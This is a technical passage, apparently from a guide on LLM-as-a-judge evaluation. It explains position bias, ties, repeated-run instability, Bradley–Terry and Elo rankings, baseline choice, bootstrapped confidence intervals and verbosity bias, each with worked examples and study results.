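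Early models trained as judges did badly on hard questions. On JudgeBench, PandaLM scored 13.1% and JudgeLM-33B scored 35.7%. Tan and colleagues point out that the human preferences and GPT-4 verdicts used to train such judges contain few difficult examples. Later trained judges improved on the models they started from. Skywork trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, and it scored 53.4%, compared with 40.9% for the original.

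Reward models, which give each answer a separate numerical score, did better still. Skywork's reward model based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 64.3%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But swapping the order of two answers can't change their separate scores, so part of the reward models' advantage may come from avoiding the inconsistent verdicts that JudgeBench counts as wrong.

In 2025 and 2026, small trained judges were competing with much larger general models. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use tools while judging, and the model scored about 70% on JudgeBench. The 82.0% judge from Wang, Liu and colleagues has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time.

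Wang, Liu and colleagues trained their judge on its reasons as well as its verdicts. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, each under 100 characters. Human experts preferred answer B because answer A left out the name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags. The model o3-mini also chose B, but its explanation cited B's emoji as a strength and included none of the experts' points. A judge that reaches the right verdict for such reasons may choose the worse answer when that answer has the emoji.

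With training on verdicts alone, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the training also rewarded reasons that matched the experts', this share fell to almost zero, and the JudgeBench score was 82.0% instead of 75.7%. However, this method requires written expert reasons for thousands of comparisons.

A judge trained on one kind of question may do badly on another. The trained judges here are based on Qwen, Llama or Gemma models, so they can also inherit the preferences of their model family. A small trained judge suits a team that runs the same kind of comparison very often and can check the judge's verdicts against human ones. For a new or varied set of questions, a strong general model is the safer choice.

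### When the judge changes

A provider will eventually retire the judge model or release a better one. Yang, Hou and Yang studied the effects of such changes in an audit published in July 2026. They tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, and used two models from other families as references.

| Test | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
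|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 419 pairs | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM's test set, 894 pairs | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena sample, 1,997 pairs | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict, 200 single answers | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The larger Qwen model was much better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM's test set. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a statistically reliable improvement, both from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before it. The audit covers only two families in detail, so other upgrades may bring larger gains. But no judge was best on all four tests, so a team needs to test a new judge on its own kind of question.

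Two equally accurate judges can give the same candidate very different win rates. Suppose a candidate deserves to win 50 of 100 comparisons, and each judge gets 20 of the 100 wrong. If the first judge's errors all favour the candidate and the second's all go against it, its win rate is 70% with the first judge and 30% with the second. Real errors are seldom so one-sided, but *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* shows that they can depend heavily on which model is being judged.

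*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that choosing a judge only by its agreement with people can hide the judge's own preferences. For example, of the four judges it examined, three preferred longer answers and one did not.

After changing the judge model, as after changing the template, the saved answers need to be judged again. It helps to do this while the old judge is still available, because running both judges on the same answers shows how much of any difference in the results comes from the judge.

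### What to record

Readers can interpret or repeat a result only if they know exactly how the judge ran. The audit recommends reporting several of the items below, and the experiments in this section show why the others matter.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | A name such as "GPT-5-Chat-Latest" can refer to different versions over time |
| Reasoning level, temperature and output limit | o3-mini gained about ten points on JudgeBench from its reasoning setting |
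| Full template, including any examples | Morandi's new prompt alone added 9.4 points |
| Rule for reading verdicts, and the number that were unreadable | Software may turn an unreadable verdict into a vote |
| Panel members and each one's verdicts | Readers can check for shared errors and remove judges that were also candidates |
| The judge's full outputs | A team can correct a reading error without paying for new verdicts |

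Yang, Hou and Yang had pairs of judges debate each LLMBar question for up to three rounds. When the small Qwen3-1.7B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But their software counted an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A, so some of the gain may have come from verdicts becoming readable rather than from the debate. They couldn't tell how much, because they hadn't saved the judges' full outputs or recorded how often verdicts were unreadable.

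## Handling answer order, ties and repeated runs

A judge's verdict can change when the same answers appear in a different order, because some judges pick an answer based on its position in the prompt. Researchers call this position bias. A judge may also give different verdicts by chance when the same prompt is run again.

### The swap test

To test for position bias, a program runs the judge twice on the same two answers, swapping their order the second time. If the judge picks the first position both times, it has chosen two different answers, so at least one verdict is wrong.

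Zheng and colleagues (2023) had models judge pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of the pairs, chose whichever answer came first on 30.0% and chose whichever came second on 5.0%. If its inconsistent verdicts had been due to chance alone, they would have favored each position about equally often. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first on 75.0% of the pairs.

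The judge gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 86% of pairs for mathematics and coding, 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. On 60% of humanities pairs, it chose whichever answer came first both times. Answers to open questions seldom contain a single error that settles the comparison.

Judges are also more consistent when one model is much better than the other. GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B and 98.8% with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Position bias therefore does the most harm when the models are close in quality, which is when people most need a reliable ranking.

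### What order does to a win rate

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 100 questions, in both orders, and never declares a tie.

| Judge's choices over the two orders | Pairs | A's wins when shown first | A's wins when shown second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A both times | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| B both times | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Whichever answer is first | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Whichever answer is second | 6 | 0 | 6 |
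| Total | 100 | 69 | 51 |

A's win rate is 69% when its answers come first and 51% when they come second, which averages to 60%. Counting the 30 inconsistent pairs as ties also gives 60%, because A gets 45 wins plus half of 30. Leaving those pairs out gives 45 wins out of 70, or 64%, but this covers only the questions where the judge picks the same answer in both orders.

If the judge can declare ties, averaging the results from the two answer orders can give a different score from Zheng and colleagues' stricter rule, which requires a win in both orders. If the judge picks answer A in one order and calls a tie in the other, averaging gives A three quarters of a win, while the stricter rule gives it half. A team should state which rule it used.

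A fixed order shifts the win rate by half the difference between the two kinds of inconsistent pair, which here is (24 − 6) ÷ 2 = 9 points. This error doesn't cancel out when the same order is used for every candidate, because its size depends on the opponent. In Zheng and colleagues' data, always showing GPT-3.5 first would have raised its win rate by about 11 points against Vicuna-13B but by less than 1 point against LLaMA-13B.

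### Position bias in newer judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of MT-Bench answers, shown in both orders. It measured bias as the distance between the first position's share of wins and 50%, so the 59% share in the example above is a bias of 0.09. Bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083.

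A judge can have almost no overall position bias and still give many inconsistent verdicts, if half of them favour the first position and half the second. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict. Among the 16 judges in that part of the study, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench pairs. The researchers switched off reasoning mode in the judges that have one, so those models might do better in normal use.

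The 2023 judges mostly favoured the first position, but some newer ones favour the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. In both orders, it picked the summary shown second for 794 of these pairs and the one shown first for only one pair. But Norman and colleagues measured a bias of just 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench, so a judge's result on one kind of text is a poor guide to its result on another.

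The order in which the prompt presents two answers can also change the verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian newspaper and kept the summaries to similar lengths. Four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner every time. GPT-OSS-120b picked a different winner when the order was reversed on 24% of pairs, the lowest rate of the four, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%, the highest.

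The researchers ran the test twice, once with the article before the summaries in the prompt and once with it after them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first-listed summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second-listed summary in both orders on 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%. A team that rearranges its template therefore needs to repeat the swap test.

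### What an "equal" option changes

A judge that can't separate two answers might pick by position because it has to pick something. Letting it answer "equal" should then help. Zarei and colleagues tested this by adding the option to their prompt. These are the results for GPT-5-mini with the article first:

| Verdicts over the two orders | Forced choice | With "equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Same summary both times | 72.9% | 48.2% |
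| Same position both times | 27.1% | 12.8% |
| "Equal" in one order only | n/a | 26.4% |
| "Equal" both times | n/a | 12.6% |

Outright contradictions fell by half, but on another 26.4% of pairs the judge picked a winner in one order and called the summaries equal in the other. Total disagreement between the two orders therefore rose from 27.1% to 39.2%, with increases in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

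DeepSeek-V3.1 used "equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, but its disagreement still rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The new wording had strengthened its preference for the first position.

The "equal" option worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of each summary separately, then compared the two on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Adding both the analysis and the option reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging on the same four criteria without either. But judging by criteria had usually increased disagreement. For GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement was 36.0% with both additions, compared with 28.0% when the judge simply had to choose the better summary overall.

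Much of the improvement came from ties. With both measures in place, the judges called the summaries equal in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and consistently picked a winner on only 9% to 29%. The ties may be correct for fluency, since most of the summaries were probably well written. But they also pull every win rate towards 50% and make models harder to rank. The study had no human verdicts, so we can't tell whether people would also have called those summaries equal.

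### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Cost per question | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Judge both orders and count conflicts as ties | Two calls | No winner on conflicting pairs |
| Choose the order at random | One call | More chance variation, and conflicts stay hidden |
| Add worked examples to the prompt | One call, at four times the price in 2023 | Bias can remain or change direction |
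| Average the judge's probabilities over both orders | Two calls, with access to the probabilities | Winners can depend on very small differences |

Judging each pair of answers in both orders is the safest default. It removes the effect of position from the win rate and identifies the questions on which the verdict changes with the order.

Judging each pair once, in random order, takes half as many calls as judging it in both orders and gives the same win rate on average. In the example with 100 questions, A's win rate would still average 60%, but the random order would decide the winner of each of the 30 inconsistent pairs. Repeating the random assignment would usually give a result between 55% and 65%. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 58% to 62%. If a team has enough questions, using 1,000 calls to judge 1,000 questions once each gives a slightly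 more precise win rate than judging 500 twice.

Worked examples raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% in 2023, but they also shifted its bias from the first position to the second. When shown each pair in both orders, it chose whichever answer came first both times on 10.0% of pairs, and whichever came second both times on 12.5%. GPT-3.5 changed more sharply, from favouring the first position on 50.0% of pairs to favouring the second on 28.7%. A swap test is therefore still needed with worked examples, and one call with them cost more than two calls without them.

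When swapping the order of the answers changes the judge's verdict, averaging its probabilities across both orders can resolve some of the conflicts. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 65%, so A wins. When Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities before choosing a winner, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 56.7% to 73.1%. The starting figure was low partly because conflicting verdicts earned only half a point.

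A stronger judge gives contradictory verdicts less often, so it has less to gain. Having the judge explain its reasoning before giving a verdict tends to push the probabilities towards 0% or 100%, but it still helped Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy in a version of the test without ties was 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without one.

### Consistency and accuracy

A judge that always preferred the longer answer would pass every swap test. The judges tested in 2023 were most consistent on mathematics and coding questions, but Zheng and colleagues warn that the verdicts on these questions were often wrong.

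A judge can give nearly the same verdicts every time and still be strongly biased. When Norman and colleagues gave Qwen 3 8B the same comparisons several times, its reliability was 0.992 out of 1, yet it had the largest position bias of the 21 judges. Its agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench was only 0.289, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking consistency can therefore reveal that a judge's verdicts are faulty, but showing that they are right requires comparing them with correct answers or human verdicts.

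### Separating order from chance

A judge whose verdicts vary by chance will sometimes give inconsistent verdicts in a swap test even if it has no position bias. A team can measure this chance variation separately by sending exactly the same prompt several times. Zarei and colleagues did this three times with 50 of their articles, using forced choice and placing the summaries first.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed on an identical prompt | Pairs with conflicting verdicts after a swap |
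|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45–47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31–33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42–46% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 21–26% |

Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's conflicts came from the order of the summaries. Chance could explain more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's conflicts, which fits its results on all 200 articles with the same layout, where it favoured the first position on 11% of pairs and the second on 12%.

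Many teams try to remove chance variation by setting the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found that this doesn't fully work on Google's cloud platform. Over ten identical runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped at a rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Possible causes include small rounding differences when the servers process many requests together, but Ayyagari did not test them.

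Flip rates varied widely among other judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a flip rate of 5% to 10%. In a smaller trial, one judge's flip rate was almost the same in both answer orders, at 2.86% and 2.89%, which suggests that chance variation is largely separate from position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, almost never changed its verdict on a repeated prompt but strongly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*.

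### The repeated-run study

Yagubyan's "The Coin Flip Judge?", from June 2026, has many more runs per question but separates the effect of answer order from random variation less clearly. Its two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, repeated each of the 29 comparisons 50 times. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. If a judge picks A 40 times, B 8 times and a tie twice, its flip rate is 20%.

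| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate, temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate, temperature 1 | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Highest flip rate for one task | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Average flip rate, temperature 0 (10 runs) | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The flip rate varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Averaged over both judges, 14 tasks had a flip rate of 2.9%, and the other 15 had one of 23.6%. The stable tasks mostly involved knowledge, roleplay or extracting information, and the unstable ones were mostly coding, writing or reasoning.

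Yagubyan describes the flips as changes between identical evaluations, but the order of the answers was random in each run. A deterministic judge that always picked the first answer shown would choose each answer about half the time, so its flip rate would be near 50%. The reported rates may therefore reflect position bias as well as random variation in the judge's verdicts.

The study's evidence of position bias is also unclear. GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict was "A" on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first position. But the paper also uses "A" to label the answers GPT-4o-mini wrote, and Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference may explain part of the result.

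### How many runs are enough

Yagubyan calculated how often a smaller number of runs would give the same majority verdict as all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 runs on average, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 unstable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs weren't enough to reach 95%.

Yagubyan recommends at least 10 runs at temperature zero in random order, 20 runs and two judges for published results, and 50 runs for leaderboards or decisions about releasing a model. These numbers come from testing two small judges on pairs of answers chosen to be close, so stronger judges or pairs with clearer differences may need fewer runs.

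A ranking of models needs fewer runs than a verdict on an individual question, because chance errors in opposite directions partly cancel out over hundreds of questions. In Ayyagari's main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked ten models, and the models in its top three or top five stayed the same in all ten runs. The less stable Claude Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge and publishing the flip rate with the ranking. The flip rate shows how stable the judge is, but the choice of questions can add more uncertainty than the judge does.

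Repeated runs need to cover both orders equally. In the example with 100 pairs, if A's answers always came first, a judge with no random variation would give A a 69% win rate whether it ran once or fifty times.

At the 2024 price of $20 per 1,000 judgments, judging 500 questions once in each order costs $20, and repeating that five times costs $100. When individual verdicts matter, Yagubyan suggests 5 to 10 runs on every question, then 20 to 50 on those that remain uncertain. If 28% of the questions remained uncertain, 10 runs on all 500 and 20 more on the uncertain ones would take 7,800 judgments and cost $156. Running every question 30 times would take 15,000 judgments and cost $300.

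## Turning verdicts into a ranking

When every candidate faces the same baseline, a team can rank them by win rate. This stops working when candidates face different opponents, because winning 60% of comparisons with weak models may take less ability than winning 50% with strong ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena's rankings, warns that simple averages can mislead for this reason. Chatbot Arena and many tests with model judges instead use the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for each candidate's opponents when estimating its strength.

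### The Bradley–Terry model

The formula gives each model i a strength s_i. The chance that model i beats model j is:

P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) ÷ (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. Only the difference between strengths matters, so a program can set one model's strength to zero. The difference equals the log-odds of a win, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the chance of winning. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952, but *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 analysis of chess.

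Suppose model A beats the baseline 70% of the time and model B beats it 60% of the time. With the baseline's strength set to zero, A's strength is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85 and B's is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41. The difference is 0.44, so:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.44)) = 0.61

The formula predicts that A will beat B about 61% of the time, although nobody has compared them directly.

With more models, a program searches for the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The formula does not cover ties, so *SciArena* (2025), a site where people vote on answers to scientific questions, counts half of them as wins for one model and half as wins for the other.

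If every candidate has faced only the baseline, Bradley–Terry strengths rank the candidates in the same order as their win rates, because each strength is the log-odds of one win rate. The two methods can produce different orders only when candidates have faced different opponents. Some tests convert the strengths back into percentages, which are easier to read. Arena-Hard-Auto reports a win rate against its baseline. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people vote on browser games built by AI agents, reports the expected win rate against an average opponent, so it needs no baseline.

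### Elo ratings

Elo ratings in most model rankings are Bradley–Terry strengths on a different scale:

rating = 400 × s ÷ ln 10 + a constant

One unit of strength equals about 174 points. If the baseline is rated 1000, A is rated 1147 and B is rated 1070. The 77-point gap again means that A should win 61% of the time, and a 100-point gap would mean 64%. Arena calls its own conversion to this scale "purely cosmetic".

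In chess, the original Elo system updates both players' ratings after each game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. This makes sense for players whose ability changes, but a saved set of answers stays the same. Bradley–Terry uses all the verdicts at once, so their order has no effect.

### When a direct comparison disagrees

Suppose someone then compares A and B directly, and A wins only 45% of the time instead of the predicted 61%. With 500 questions in each comparison, a 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible cause is that the judge detects B's mistakes when the baseline's answer gets the same points right, but misses them when A's answer doesn't mention those points.

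The ranking now depends on which results the team uses, because A does better against the baseline but B wins the direct comparison. If each of the three pairs has 100 comparisons, A has 70 + 45 = 115 wins and B has 60 + 55 = 115. When all pairs have met equally often, the Bradley–Terry order depends only on total wins, so A and B get the same strength. The fitted formula predicts that A and B will each beat the baseline 65% of the time and beat each other 50% of the time, which matches none of the three results.

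These preferences are inconsistent with the formula, but they aren't circular. B beats A and both beat the baseline, so the order B, A, baseline agrees with every winner. The preferences violate a stricter assumption, which *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) calls strong stochastic transitivity. If B is better than A, and A beats the baseline 70% of the time, B should beat the baseline at least 70% of the time. In a circle, A would beat the baseline, the baseline would beat B, and B would beat A, so no ranking could agree with all three results.

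### How often judges contradict themselves

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such contradictions in AlpacaEval. They had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo judge 20 models' answers in pairs, twice in each order. For each pair of answers, they averaged the judge's probabilities and called the result a tie if the average fell between 47.5% and 52.5%. They then took three models at a time and counted the instructions on which the three results contradicted one another.

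| Judge and models compared | Contradictions, with near-ties counted as ties | Contradictions, with near-ties counted as wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, three models far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three similar models | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, three models far apart | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, three similar models | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The larger figures include cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. These aren't necessarily mistakes, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. True circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were much rarer.

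Position bias was involved in most of the contradictions among the three similar models. Of GPT-4 Turbo's 68 contradictions, 67 were on instructions where swapping the answers changed at least one preference. Having the judge explain its reasoning first made it more consistent between the two orders, but raised the number of contradictions from 68 to 153. Using a checklist without reasoning only reduced the number from 68 to 64.

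Most of these contradictions disappeared when Xu and colleagues calculated win rates over all the instructions. They found no circles among the 20 models, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time. It won 72%, though chance might explain a difference that small.

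The ranking depended on which model was the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two of the rankings. These figures can make small changes look large, since swapping two neighbouring models changes both their ranks.

### Tournaments

One remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the results. Xu and colleagues checked how well this matched Chatbot Arena's ranking of the same 20 models. Their correlations imply the following numbers of pairs in the opposite order, out of 190:

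| | One baseline | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| Without a correction for answer length | 35 | 30 |
| With a correction for answer length | 17 | 13 |

The tournament fixed four or five pairs and took ten times as many comparisons, while the length correction alone fixed 18 and needed no extra verdicts.

Xu and colleagues also propose SWIM, a tournament that needs fewer pairings. SWIM first pairs each new model with a random opponent to get a rough estimate of its strength. It then pairs the model with the opponent closest to it in strength, and updates the estimate after each match. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the number of models already ranked, so the twentieth model faces five opponents instead of 19. Ranking all 20 takes 65 pairings instead of 190, and the results matched Chatbot Arena's nearly as closely as the full round robin's did.

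### Choosing the baseline

Most tests still use one baseline because it requires fewer comparisons. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of baseline matters. They had five open-weight judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, which took about 866,000 comparisons. They then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with one baseline, and repeated this with each of the 22 models as the baseline.

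With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling ability. The ranking based on it ordered only 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently from the full tournament. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set, with 21 pairs ordered differently. The ranking based on o3 also had the lowest correlation with Chatbot Arena's, at 0.324 compared with an average of 0.480.

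The strongest model makes a poor baseline because it wins too often. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which all candidates lose doesn't help rank them. Two candidates got different verdicts on an average of only 45% of prompts with o3 as the baseline, compared with 61% with o3-mini.

A baseline that is too weak causes the same problem in reverse. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on AlpacaEval with 11 models, using the old Falcon 40B as the baseline ranked 11 of the 55 pairs in a different order from the full tournament. With Mixtral 8x22B, a stronger model, as the baseline, only one pair was in a different order.

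Bradley–Terry strengths can't recover the missing information. Suppose model A wins 495 of 500 comparisons with a very weak baseline and model B wins 490. The formula predicts that A will beat B 67% of the time, but that prediction depends on a difference of five verdicts.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge. But they compare the best and worst of 22 baselines with the best and worst of only five judges, and a larger group is likely to have more extreme members. Most of the baselines in the middle also gave similar rankings. In *LaoBench* (2025), a test of models' Lao, changing the baseline to Claude Opus 4.1 shifted the win rates but left the ranking largely stable. The safest conclusion is that a team should avoid using the strongest and weakest models as baselines and will need a new baseline as the candidates improve.

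A small trial can show which baselines to avoid. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative baselines. With only three models, judging all three pairs takes no more comparisons than judging each model against an outside baseline. If the question is whether a new version improves on the old one, the old version is the natural baseline, however strong or weak it is.

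### Giving large wins more weight

Arena-Hard-Auto's triple weight for large wins and losses gives this score:

weighted win rate = (3 × large wins + slight wins + ½ × ties) ÷ (3 × large wins and losses + slight wins and losses + ties)

This can reverse the order of two candidates:

| | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Large wins | 0 | 30 |
| Slight wins | 60 | 20 |
| Slight losses | 20 | 50 |
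| Large losses | 20 | 0 |
| Ordinary win rate | 60% | 50% |
| Weighted win rate | 43% | 69% |

X wins more often, but its losses are worse. The weighted score suits a user who would accept a slightly weaker answer on most questions to avoid a very bad one on a few.

Li, Chiang and colleagues say in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) that the extra penalty for large losses separates models effectively. The penalty can also change scores considerably. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.6 under the official method. Stanford AIMS Lab lists the same model at 68.5 using a plain average of the five verdict levels, where a slight win earns 0.75 points and a large win earns 1.

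The effect of the weighting depends on the judge. Li and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus tended not to call one answer much better, even when it had identified an error, while GPT-4 Turbo penalised such errors heavily. A weight of three therefore changes GPT-4 Turbo's rankings more. The weighting also makes the score depend more on a few verdicts, so a few wrong ones can distort it more.

### Sampling error

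A win rate also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If a team could draw a new set of similar questions, the result would be slightly different. For a win rate p over n questions, without ties, the margin of a 95% confidence interval is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a candidate with a win rate of 60%, this gives:

| Number of questions | Margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|
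| 80, as in MT-Bench | ±10.7 points | 49.3% to 70.7% |
| 500, as in Arena-Hard-Auto | ±4.3 points | 55.7% to 64.3% |
| 805, as in AlpacaEval | ±3.4 points | 56.6% to 63.4% |

With 80 questions, a 60% win rate isn't enough to be confident that the candidate is better than the baseline. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Judging 500 questions in both orders produces 1,000 verdicts, but there are still only 500 questions. Putting 1,000 into the formula would give a margin of 3.0 points, which is too small if the judge nearly always reaches the same verdict in both orders.

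Telling two similar candidates apart can take more questions than these tests contain. Suppose one candidate does better on 55% of the questions where their verdicts against the baseline differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a test needs 617 questions with differing verdicts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting that many takes about 1,372 questions in total with o3 as the baseline, or 1,012 with the most informative baseline. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750.

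### Bootstrapping

The simple formula doesn't cover weighted verdicts or Bradley–Terry strengths, so many teams use bootstrapping. For a test with 500 questions, the program works as follows:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Recalculate every model's score from the verdicts on the drawn questions.
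3. Repeat this many times and sort each model's scores.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of them.

On Arena-Hard-Auto's April 2024 leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4, with an interval from 57.1 to 62.8. An older GPT-4 version scored 37.9 and Mistral Large scored 37.7, but their intervals overlapped almost completely, so these results don't justify ranking one above the other. The baseline scored exactly 50, with no margin of error, because its win rate against itself is 50% by definition.

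Li and colleagues used 100 rounds, which leaves only two or three scores beyond each end of the interval, so the endpoints are imprecise. *Behind Aggregate Scores* used 20,000 and drew all the verdicts on a question together. Drawing them separately, or treating a large win as three separate wins, can make the interval too narrow. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the site's leaderboard, calculates its intervals with a formula instead, which is faster.

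A small change in score can move a model several places. *Behind Aggregate Scores* had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and a baseline three times, with identical instructions. The verdict changed between runs on 21.2% of prompts, but most of these changes cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point. Yet when the study added GPT-4.1 mini to a leaderboard of 28 models, it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs, because several of its neighbours had scores within about two points of one another.

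### What the intervals leave out

Bootstrapping resamples the verdicts the judge has already given. If the judge favours a certain kind of answer, that bias remains in every resample, and the confidence interval can be narrow around the wrong score.

Li and colleagues scored several models with two judges. Yi-34B-Chat scored 23.1, with an interval from 21.3 to 25.1, when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and 46.6 when Claude 3 Opus was. The order of some models also changed. The older GPT-4 version was almost 15 points ahead of Yi-34B-Chat with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but 16 points behind it with Claude 3 Opus. More questions of the same kind would narrow both judges' intervals without showing which judge was right.

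Some rankings add terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model to reduce the bias these features cause, and human verdicts on a sample of the questions can help correct other biases. *JudgeArena* (2026) compared Elo ratings from a model judge with ratings from human votes for 20 models, and the two sets of ratings differed by 54 points on average. An error of that size would make it look as if one of two equally good models should win 58% of the time. Part of the difference is probably sampling error, since the model judge's ratings came from only 2,000 comparisons.

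The intervals also assume that the questions are a random sample of the work people care about. Resampling Arena-Hard-Auto's English prompts never produces a Korean one, so a model that writes poor Korean could still have a high score with a narrow interval.

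## Separating length and formatting from quality

Many judge models rate longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing, a tendency called verbosity bias. Headings, bold text and bulleted lists can also raise an answer's rating. A narrow confidence interval doesn't show whether a model won because its answers were better or because they were longer.

Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias by padding 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items in front of the originals, so a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in two (8.7%). All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical.

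Ordinary instructions to the candidate model can also change the results. Dubois and colleagues added one sentence to the candidates' prompts in AlpacaEval. When instructed to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own normal answers, which served as the baseline. When instructed to give "as much detail as possible", it won 64.3%. Because the same model wrote all the answers, the 41-point difference came from the instruction alone.

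### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a candidate's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They estimate this with a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a win from several factors. For each question:

log-odds of a win = model term + length coefficient × tanh(d ÷ σ) + question term

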